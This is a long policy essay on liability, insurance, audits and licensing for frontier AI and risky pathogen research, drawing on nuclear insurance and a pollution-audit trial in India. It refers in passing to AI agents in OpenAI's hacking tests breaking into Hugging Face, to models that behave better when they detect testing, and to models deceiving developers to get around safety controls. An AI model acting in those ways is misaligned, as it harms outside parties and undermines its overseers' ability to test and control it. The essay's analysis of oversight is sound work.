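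AI most clearly fails the condition that losses be independent. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, it will face more than 20 of them in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the customers use the same AI model, and every claim comes from a fault that affects them all at once, the insurer will on average owe nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average yearly cost is still $100 million, but the insurer must be able to pay a hundred times that at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments.

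Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but these are a poor guide to the risks of current AI. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an AI agent can complete doubles about every four months, so a claim from two years ago concerns a much weaker system. They suggest that insurers test the customer's system instead, for instance by trying to trick it or feeding it faulty data. Such tests could show that one company's agent makes more mistakes than another's, but they can reveal much less about the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. To estimate that chance, insurers have to model the chain of failures step by step, as they do for nuclear reactors.

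Some losses would be too large to insure even with perfect data. Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, whose combined capital the broker Aon estimated at about $715 billion at the end of 2024. In October 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, or 22 times as much. About half of that was the value they put on deaths and poor health, but the lost output by itself, $7.6 trillion, was more than ten times reinsurers' capital. Reinsurers hold the same capital against hurricanes and earthquakes, so they could not commit all of it to pandemics. Even the $160 billion that one developer needs in the example would take up more than a fifth of that capital.

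### Adding the danger to the cost of research

In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie propose that funders count the expected harm to the public as part of a project's cost. Suppose a flu experiment needs $2 million for staff and equipment and carries $5 million of expected harm. It would compete for funding as a $7 million project. A version with a weakened virus and $100,000 of expected harm would count as a $2.1 million project, so the scientists would have a good reason to choose it if it answered the same question.

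Under this scheme nobody has to put a price on the benefits. Farquhar and colleagues think that is an advantage, because researchers can list the steps by which a virus might escape but often can't predict what they might discover. Scientists would still judge scientific merit, while risk specialists would price the danger.

The proposal has two versions. In the first, the law would make laboratories strictly liable for accidents and require them to insure against that liability. The grant would include the premium. In the second, a public body would assess the risk, convert the expected deaths and other harm into money, and charge the laboratory that amount before the work began.

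Only the central charge covers misuse as well as accidents. A liability insurer pays what the laboratory legally owes, and a laboratory may owe nothing if a terrorist uses its published paper to make a virus. The insurer would therefore expect few successful claims and leave most of this risk out of the premium. The public body could include it, because it would base the charge on an estimate made in advance and nobody would have to trace an attack to a particular paper. This matters for the flu experiments because Gryphon Scientific concluded in its assessment that the security risks looked at least as large as the risk of accidents.

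But misuse is harder to estimate than accidents, and universities could lobby the public body for a low figure. The body would lose nothing if its estimate were wrong, whereas an insurer that underestimates a risk may have to pay for the mistake. The charge also wouldn't automatically compensate victims. Farquhar and colleagues suggest spending part of it on preparing for accidents and attacks, so victims would still need a separate promise of payment.

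Both versions could discourage laboratories from reporting accidents, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers from raising premiums after a report. That would protect laboratories that report accidents, but it would also weaken the link between a laboratory's premium and how careful it is, and insurers would have to rely more on inspections.

Putting a price on laboratory risk doesn't settle the dispute about how large the risk is. A flu laboratory's yearly charge could be £70,000, which would hardly affect a grant, or £2.3 trillion, which would amount to a ban, depending on whose estimate the public body believed. Farquhar and colleagues reply that funders already make such estimates implicitly and that an explicit number is easier to challenge. They also accept that no insurer could cover the worst pandemics, and would leave those to regulators.

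### Who pays after a nuclear accident

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance, payments from the whole industry and a limit on liability. The amounts below, for large commercial reactors, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses American reactors.)

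| Tier | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site where the accident happens | Up to $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge on the second | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts | No set amount |

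The average site pays about $1.5 million a year for the first tier. Owners pay nothing into the second tier until an accident exceeds $500 million, and then at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year. Collecting the full amount would therefore take more than six years, which protects owners from a sudden bill but could delay payment to victims.

After a severe release of radiation, the reactor's owner has to give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove the owner was careless. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. No American accident has yet cost more than the first tier covers, so the second tier has never had to raise money.

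Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer of this system, but it has made no firm promise to pay for accidents at commercial reactors. According to U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress would "thoroughly review" an accident that exceeded the limit and take whatever action was necessary. The act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Victims would bear the losses above the limit until Congress voted to help them, and then taxpayers probably would. The government does give contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites a *backstop*, a promise to pay losses above what firms and insurers can cover. It covers their liability up to $16.6 billion.

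### Is the nuclear cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. *Catastrophic Liability (2025)* points out that a cap on liability doesn't limit the harm. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The agency calculates that the American liability limit for a similar disaster would be $47.8 billion, counting the second tier once for each reactor.

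The cap is a subsidy to reactor owners, but its size depends on the probability of a major accident, which nobody knows well. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $90 billion, the uncovered $73.7 billion is worth about $740,000 a year, compared with an average premium of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the uncovered part is worth $7.4 million a year.

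Supporters of the act can reply that unlimited liability would also leave victims unpaid. A company worth $10 billion could pay at most $10 billion, while the act makes up to $16.3 billion available. For a company of that size, the cap doesn't reduce what victims can collect.

After an accident at its reactor, a company worth $50 billion owes the second tier the same amount per reactor as every other owner, and the cap protects the rest of its wealth from victims' claims. It would still lose the reactor and face clean-up costs, so it has reasons to be careful, but few of them come from the act. The act is much better at securing compensation than at deterring accidents. Deterrence depends mostly on the NRC's inspections and licences.

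Trout and colleagues note that the system has made the government a modest profit. This profit is weak evidence that the cap is cheap for taxpayers, because an insurer of rare disasters looks profitable until a disaster happens.

### Strict but limited liability for AI

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes applying the pattern of nuclear liability to developers of frontier AI models. They would be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would be capped, they would have to insure it, and nobody else would be liable to the victims.

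Trout argues that insurance premiums would be prohibitive without a cap on liability, and that a developer can't pay more than it owns anyway. A cap well above the developer's wealth, backed by compulsory insurance, would therefore increase what it has at stake. He also expects that a cap much above about $200 billion would make companies do less work without making them more careful.

In the example, a $200 billion cap is high enough to make the $80 million precaution worthwhile for the developer. If the precaution cost $150 million, the developer would buy it only if it were liable for at least $300 billion of the loss, even though the precaution would still prevent $500 million of expected harm. Trout may be right that few useful precautions are so expensive, but he gives little evidence.

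Making only the developer liable simplifies lawsuits and spares insurers from setting aside money for the same loss under several companies' policies. But a software company that skipped a cheap check on its customers would then owe the victims nothing. Trout and colleagues point out that such laws generally let the liable company recover money from others afterwards, which would restore some of the software company's incentive to run the check.

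### When insurers reduce risk

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether insurance makes accidents less likely or only spreads their cost. An insured company loses less from an accident, so it may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. The insurer can counteract this by inspecting the company, charging careless customers more or refusing to cover them, or paying for safety research. Insurance reduces risk only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

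He expects insurers to be most useful for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. A company already loses sales when its product injures its customers, so an insurer adds less there. Developers are also more likely to be overconfident about a disaster they have never seen.

Trout therefore prefers a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes over a broad one that includes everyday errors. He would like one specialised insurer to cover the few leading developers, ideally a *mutual* (an insurer owned by its customers). With no competitors, it couldn't lose business by insisting on strict inspections, and it could fund safety research without rival insurers benefiting for free. He would bar developers from using an insurer that they own outright and that covers only them, since they would in effect be insuring themselves.

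The nuclear industry offers some support. Members of its mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. Trout's earlier paper reports that the institute once caused a utility to dismiss its chief executive by showing unheeded warnings to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Sceptics have examples of their own, in which insurers charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. A mutual avoids the price war, but the companies it inspects are also its owners. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from compulsory AI insurance. He says it didn't fund the 2025 paper.)

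Even a well-run mutual might be too small. Trout considers about $20 billion of coverage feasible. A developer with $100 billion of its own and $20 billion of insurance would have $120 billion at stake, so the precaution would save it $60 million, which is still less than the $80 million it would cost.

### What AI insurance covers now

Most AI losses that insurers would pay for today fall under policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage, and they have started to remove it. New standard wording, effective from January 2026, lets American insurers write general liability policies that exclude injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI, as the National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains. Many companies expect their general liability policy to pay when they injure a stranger. If a small company's policy has this exclusion and its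 AI system injures a passer-by, the victim may win in court and still not get paid.

Insurance against hacking has changed less. *When AI Goes Rogue* (3 December 2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, reports that AI exclusions are not yet common in cyber policies. A company in Hugging Face's position may therefore be able to claim on its own policy for repairs and lost business. The company that ran the agents is less likely to be covered for what it owes others, because its policies may require a failure of its own systems or a wrongful act. In that case the victim's insurer pays first, and unless it can recover the money from the company responsible, the cost falls on the people who bought insurance against hacking.

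A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. If the developer in the example had only $50 million at stake, its precaution would save it $25,000. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the newspaper that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells such insurance, so he has a reason to stress the shortage.

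Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They relied mostly on what insurers said publicly, so their results don't show which claims insurers would actually pay. They found three kinds of loss outside ordinary private insurance:

- A company may give an agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send messages out, a combination that attackers can exploit. Leung and colleagues think it should fix this before anyone insures it.
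- A company may deliberately exaggerate what its AI can do. Insurers have long refused to cover intentional wrongdoing.
- A fault in one widely used model may cause losses at many companies at once. Leung and colleagues consider only this problem really new.

Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they shared data on incidents and agreed on standards. For engineered pandemics or a loss of control over AI, they suggest other sources of money, including a mutual insurer and catastrophe bonds. Buyers of these bonds receive interest but lose some or all of their money if the disaster happens. Unlike the second tier of nuclear cover, the money is set aside from the start. But investors want a high return for the risk, and the bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance.

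### What a state should ask for in return

The state is the last resort. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, which halted major construction projects and grounded airlines whose loans required cover. The US government responded by promising to share insurers' losses from future attacks. Insurers resumed covering terrorism, but Trout and colleagues report evidence that the scheme has created moral hazard, because it is a straightforward subsidy.

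A government that promises in advance to pay for AI disasters can ask developers for something in exchange, such as a yearly fee or stronger security. If it waits until a disaster happens, it will probably have to help the victims anyway, but it can no longer bargain.

It also matters whether the promise protects the victims or the developer. Suppose a state pays all losses above $20 billion but can recover what it pays from the developer. A developer worth $100 billion could still lose everything it owns, and the precaution saves it $50 million. If the state instead frees the developer from paying anything above $20 billion, the precaution saves it just $10 million. Victims get the same compensation either way, but the second promise makes the disaster more likely because the developer has less reason to take the precaution.

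### Making rival AI companies pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when an AI company can't fully pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier AI companies should pay the rest. American states similarly make surviving insurers cover claims against one that has failed. Each AI company's share would depend on how risky it was, which Friedman would estimate from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

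Suppose five developers are each worth $100 billion, and one of them causes the $1 trillion disaster. It pays $100 billion, the other four pay $400 billion between them, and the victims bear the remaining $500 billion. The precaution would save each developer $50 million in expected payments, or $250 million altogether.

The developer that could take the precaution still saves only $50 million, so the scheme gives it no direct financial reason to spend $80 million. But any of its rivals would gain by contributing the missing $30 million. The rivals could also threaten to stop working with it, or all five companies could agree on binding safety rules. Friedman is counting on this kind of pressure. AI companies understand each other's work better than most regulators do, and they would share the cost of each other's mistakes.

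But companies would have to know what their rivals were doing to apply that pressure. A company can't judge a competitor's safeguards without seeing some of its secrets, and might use them to catch up. Executives who meet to agree on a safety delay could also agree to keep prices high or hinder newcomers. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would be legal under existing competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would have to be narrow, and publishing the agreements would make abuse easier to spot.

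The companies might also work together against the victims. If a court found one of them liable for more than it could pay, all the others would owe money, so they would want the defendant to win. They would have reason to pay for its lawyers and to keep quiet about evidence against it. Friedman acknowledges that his scheme has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable.

The scheme's unfairness to careful companies is harder to fix. In the example, four developers that did nothing wrong lose everything they own. Shares based on computing power or revenue reflect a company's size more than its care, so a large, cautious developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. A foreign company outside the scheme would owe nothing. Basing the shares on safety inspections would be fairer, if the inspectors were trustworthy.

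When one reactor owner has an accident, each of the others owes at most about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge. A similar limit for AI companies would keep a careful developer in business after a rival's disaster, but it would leave more of the loss with the victims and give each company less reason to watch the others.

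## What can outside auditors find out, and who controls them?

An outside auditor can usually find out whether an AI company follows its own safety rules, and can find out some of what its models can do. No auditor can settle how much risk other people should have to accept. In a randomised trial in India, pollution auditors reported much more honestly once factories no longer chose and paid them. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, but the developers will hire the auditors themselves.

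### Rules, abilities and acceptable risk

People use "audit" for three jobs. In a *compliance audit*, the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own rules or the law. In a *capability test*, testers try to find out what dangerous things a model can do. In a *risk judgement*, somebody decides whether the danger that remains after precautions is acceptable.

A compliance auditor mostly needs access to records and to staff who can speak freely. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alarm. To check how OpenAI handled it, an auditor would have to see the alarm, the advice from the staff on duty and the rules in force at the time.

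If an auditor finds nothing wrong, the company probably kept its promises in the cases the auditor checked, but those promises may have been too weak. If OpenAI's rules didn't require the monitors that were missing from its hacking tests, an auditor could have found full compliance a week before the break-in. A company can also make an audit easier to pass by promising less. After Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, an auditor could no longer fault it for breaking that promise.

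Capability testers need access to the model itself, including a version without safety filters, because filters can hide abilities that an attacker might still reach. They also need specialists, computing power and enough time to try many approaches. A clean result means only that these testers, with these tools, didn't get the model to do anything dangerous. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, a tester who tries 100 runs has a 90% chance of never seeing it, but customers who run the model a million times a day will trigger it about 1,000 times daily. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave better than usual. A bad result is much stronger evidence, since a single demonstration proves that the model has the ability.

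A risk judgement draws on all of this and on facts about who uses the model and who might attack it. It also requires somebody to have set a limit on acceptable risk, as British regulators have done for industrial sites. An AI auditor usually has no such limit to apply, so if it calls the remaining risk acceptable, it is either using the developer's own threshold or giving an opinion with no special authority.

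### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. If the regulator found an auditor's reports inaccurate, it could revoke the auditor's certificate and void their reports on other factories.

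The regulator, the auditors and the factories nonetheless agreed that the audits were unreliable. A factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it usually cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably didn't take them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, to make the audits more reliable.

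The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. A random half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for real measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
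- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings had been.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a factory's pollution was below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem came largely from the incentives and not only from a few dishonest firms.

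Factories under the new system also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those far above the limit, so they had the most to lose from an honest report.

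Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They also caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

Rechecking an inspection works well for factory pollution, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. It should work nearly as well for AI compliance audits, because a second auditor can look up whether anyone followed up an alarm. It works less well for tests of what an AI system can do. If both testers use the same weak method, they will miss the same ability, and the recheck will make a wrong result look reliable. A second auditor can't check a risk judgement against a true reading, because there isn't one.

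Gujarat also had hundreds of factories to audit, whereas only a handful of frontier developers exist and few people are qualified to examine them. Many of those people have worked for a developer or might like to, so choosing among them at random would offer less protection. The regulator in Gujarat could also fine or close a factory, and honest reports might have changed little if nobody had acted on them.

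Even so, the trial gives good reason to distrust any system in which the company picks and pays its auditor and nobody checks the work. A state could choose the auditor of each AI developer, pay for the audits from a levy on all developers, and repeat part of the work without warning. DNA suppliers will soon face a similar surprise check, when government testers try to slip dangerous orders past their screening.

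### What three states require of developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model before deploying it. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

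New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template that both share with California's law, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. In California and Illinois, the deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (for Illinois, see Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

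Only Illinois requires an audit. The developer hires the auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must be an expert in the safety of frontier models and have no financial conflicts of interest. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and whether the developer substantially complies with the act.

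The table compares these laws with two that California passed in September 2026.

| Law | Who chooses the auditor | Who sees the result | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No audit required | The public sees the developer's own reports, and the state receives incident reports | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | No audit required | Much the same as in California | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
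| SB 315, Illinois | The developer | The public and the state see a summary and a redacted report | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| SB 813, California | The developer, if it wants an audit | The law doesn't require anyone to publish the findings | A bad auditor can lose its official designation |
| AB 1405, California | The law doesn't change who chooses | The company under audit | A bad auditor can lose its registration |

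The deadlines for reporting incidents are short, but many incidents don't have to be reported. California's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. After documenting the Medicare breach internally, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the relevant Australian agency, almost twice California's limit. But the breach injured nobody, so California probably wouldn't have required a report. When a report is required, the developer sends it to a state office, and it helps the victim only if somebody passes it on.

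Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to disclose their rules and undergo a compliance audit, which checks whether they follow them. The public can draw its own conclusions, but the law doesn't give the state the power to declare a model good or bad. For that reason, the law firm Akerman loosely compares it to American securities law. This approach makes sense for investors, who can sell their shares in a company that takes too many risks, but a stranger who might catch an engineered virus has no shares to sell or subscription to cancel.

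Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which OpenAI was spending roughly every two days to search its records for incidents. A fine that size would give the developer in the invented example almost no reason to buy an $80 million precaution. Bad publicity could matter more. A published finding that a developer ignored its own rules could also help a victim prove carelessness in an ordinary lawsuit, unless the developer had redacted the relevant passage.

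### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both concern the auditors, and neither makes any developer hire one.

SB 813 creates an official status for AI auditors, called "independent verification organizations". By 2028, a state agency must write the criteria for gaining that status and the procedures for revoking it. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the company under assessment pay the auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out outright bribes, but auditors still have an incentive to please the company so that it hires them again. The same incentive corrupted audits in Gujarat, where a factory could hire a different auditor the following year.

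Designated auditors must report to the state once a year on their methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require them to report what they found at a particular company. If a victim sues, an audit of the developer to an official standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an earlier version, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

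AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI systems for compliance with California law must first register with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says that an auditor can't judge its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. It must keep its evidence for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an offending auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

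The most useful rule may be that each audit report must list material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. A reader could then tell whether an auditor who found no problems had searched thoroughly or had seen only what the company chose to show. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company it audited, which already knows what it withheld.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company later has much the same reason to be lenient as one who hopes for another contract.

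### Federal bills and voluntary promises

In July 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Frontier Act, which would require advanced AI developers to be open about their work, report incidents and accept independent evaluation (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). It had not become law by late November, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three state laws already amount to a national framework, since the leading developers have to comply with all of them.

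The White House has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The fines in Illinois matter less than they might seem to, because these companies could easily afford them. The bigger difference is that a signatory can abandon the accord as soon as it becomes inconvenient, whereas a developer in Illinois would have to break the law or get the legislature to change it.

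In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

An evaluator who is at the company every day could notice things that a yearly auditor would only read about afterwards. OpenAI's staff had weeks of warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, and an embedded evaluator who saw them could have objected before the attack began.

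But people who work closely with a company's staff may come to see things as the staff do. Duflo and colleagues cite research by psychologists who believe that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The results from Gujarat suggest that better incentives can counteract this, but the pollution auditors there spent about three days a year at each factory, so the results are only weak reassurance about embedded evaluators. The pledges would be worth more if somebody other than the developer chose the evaluators and the evaluators could publish a warning without the developer's consent.

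### How independent was METR?

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of auditors' independence, because it was an outside inquiry into a serious failure at a leading developer. METR did well on financial independence, since its stated policy in 2025 was not to accept money from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it had used free access and computing credits from them. It also published facts that embarrassed OpenAI, such as the number of agents that joined the attack. An investigator trying to please OpenAI would probably have written a gentler report.

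METR had less control over what it could see. No regulator had assigned it to the case, and no law required OpenAI to show it anything, so it could read the agents' records only with OpenAI's agreement. Its investigation focused mostly on what the agents did during the week of the break-in, but OpenAI's staff had been missing warning signs for weeks before that. The public still depends largely on OpenAI's own account of who at the company knew what, and when.

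That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether OpenAI was careless. An investigator who can't demand records can report honestly on everything it sees and still miss the most important part. The circumstances were also unusually favourable, because the break-in was already public and OpenAI had something to gain from an outsider's account. A developer whose problem is still unknown to the public has less reason to invite anyone in, and an organisation that depends on invitations may hesitate to offend the developers that issue them.

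Anyone rechecking METR's findings would need the same records. A public body with the power to demand them could reread a sample, as the technicians in Gujarat repeated a sample of the readings. Rereading would be especially valuable because METR relied heavily on AI tools that its own staff consider unreliable.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Developers might accept stricter checks if they got something in return. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to reward them with a *safe harbour*, which is legal protection for anyone who meets a stated standard. It would work as follows:

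1. A government commission licenses private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses a certifier, which audits it once a year against published standards for safety and security.
3. While the developer is certified, victims can't sue it for injuries or losses that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifier can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
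5. The commission audits the certifiers, and can revoke the licence of one that was negligent. All of that certifier's clients then lose their protection.

The safe harbour would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over the July break-in. It would cover many claims like those of the families in Florida who blame ChatGPT in part for a mass shooting. If OpenAI had been certified, the families would have to prove something worse than ordinary carelessness.

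Ball argues that AI is a platform, like electricity or the telephone. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a swindler used its lines. He imagines a world of people without higher reasoning, where someone discovers a spring whose water makes drinkers intelligent and starts selling the water. If the seller were liable for everything that customers did with their intelligence, the business would soon end.

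Negligence law doesn't go that far, because the seller would owe damages only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. An AI developer can also often recognise a request for help with a weapon and refuse it, whereas a telephone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from a legitimate one.

Ball has a better argument about who decides what care is reasonable. Under negligence law, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the standard, one case at a time, in whatever order victims happened to sue. Victims also tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault. His certifiers would be specialists, and they could revise a standard when the technology changed, before anyone got hurt.

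### Would certifiers compete to be lenient?

Ball wants several certifiers to compete, so that they experiment with better methods and keep their costs down. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient one. His remedy is that if one client causes a major harm and the commission revokes the certifier's licence, all of that certifier's clients lose their protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid certifiers with careless clients.

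This remedy may be weak against rare disasters unless routine checks catch lenient certifiers first, as the invented example shows. Suppose that a lenient certifier has five clients, and each skips the $80 million precaution and has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is then about 0.5%. A developer could avoid the resulting risk of losing its protection by moving to a strict certifier and buying the precaution, but this would be worth $80 million only if losing the protection would cost it at least $16 billion ($80 million ÷ 0.5%). If the commission's routine checks instead had a 10% chance of catching the lenient certifier, a loss of $800 million would be enough.

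Gujarat had a similar rule before the trial, but the threat had little effect because the regulator seldom looked closely at the reports. Ball's commission would audit the certifiers, which would be an improvement if the audits were frequent and thorough. It might still hesitate to revoke a licence because, with only two or three certifiers in the market, doing so could remove protection from half the industry at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

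The commission could repeat a random share of the certifiers' tests and still let certifiers compete for clients. It could also assign certifiers to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. That would stop developers from shopping for a lenient certifier, but it would also remove most of the competition that Ball values. He also suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff can come from the industry. These rules would help with bias, but a certifier would still want to keep its customers.

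### What strangers would give up

A stranger hurt through misuse of a model can currently try to show that the developer was careless. If the model were certified under the safe harbour, ordinary carelessness would no longer be enough to hold the developer liable. The stranger could still sue the person who misused the model, if that person can be found and has money. The developer and its certifier would have agreed to this arrangement without consulting the stranger.

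She would get something in return if certification prevented the injury. Ball also points out that lawsuits are a wasteful way to help victims, who receive only about half of the money paid out. The rest goes mostly to lawyers and administration. He says the American programme that compensates people injured by vaccines delivers about 85% to victims. But that programme pays victims from a fund, and his proposal doesn't include one. A fund financed by the certified developers would make the exchange much fairer.

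Ball is open to weaker forms of protection. A court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let the victim prove otherwise, much as in the early version of SB 813. (The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, since California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source and Ball was a fellow there, although he says his paper expresses only his own views.) Another option is to protect developers only when the damage is below a limit such as $500 million. Developers could then still be sued after a catastrophe, whereas the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have shielded them from those claims. However, this option would not help the family of one person killed by a misused model.

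How much compensation strangers lose under the safe harbour depends on how often they would otherwise have won in court. If courts reject most claims over misuse anyway, victims lose little, but developers also gain little beyond lower legal costs and have less reason to submit to a certifier. If courts often side with victims, many developers will want to be certified to avoid paying a great deal of compensation.

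## When should developers need permission first?

The case for requiring permission is strongest when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns, or when its victims couldn't trace it to the developer. Both conditions hold for work on pandemic viruses and, less clearly, for frontier AI. American laboratories already need permission to keep certain pathogens, whoever pays for the research. AI developers don't need a comparable licence in the United States or Europe, although the European Commission can now order a model off the market. Proposals in Washington would let the government block or shut down models. They differ most in who would have to prove what. Most would not have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

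### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer could escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, so it works best when the developer understands the risk better than an official would. A flu researcher knows her own experiment best, but a regulator that collects accident reports from every laboratory can learn about failures she has never seen. AI developers have a bigger advantage over regulators because they have the models and the test results and employ many of the specialists. This is the best argument against licensing AI, but it is weaker when a developer misreads what it knows,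 as OpenAI did with the warning signs before the July break-in. A licensing authority can also reduce the developer's advantage by refusing to consider an application until the developer hands over its evidence.

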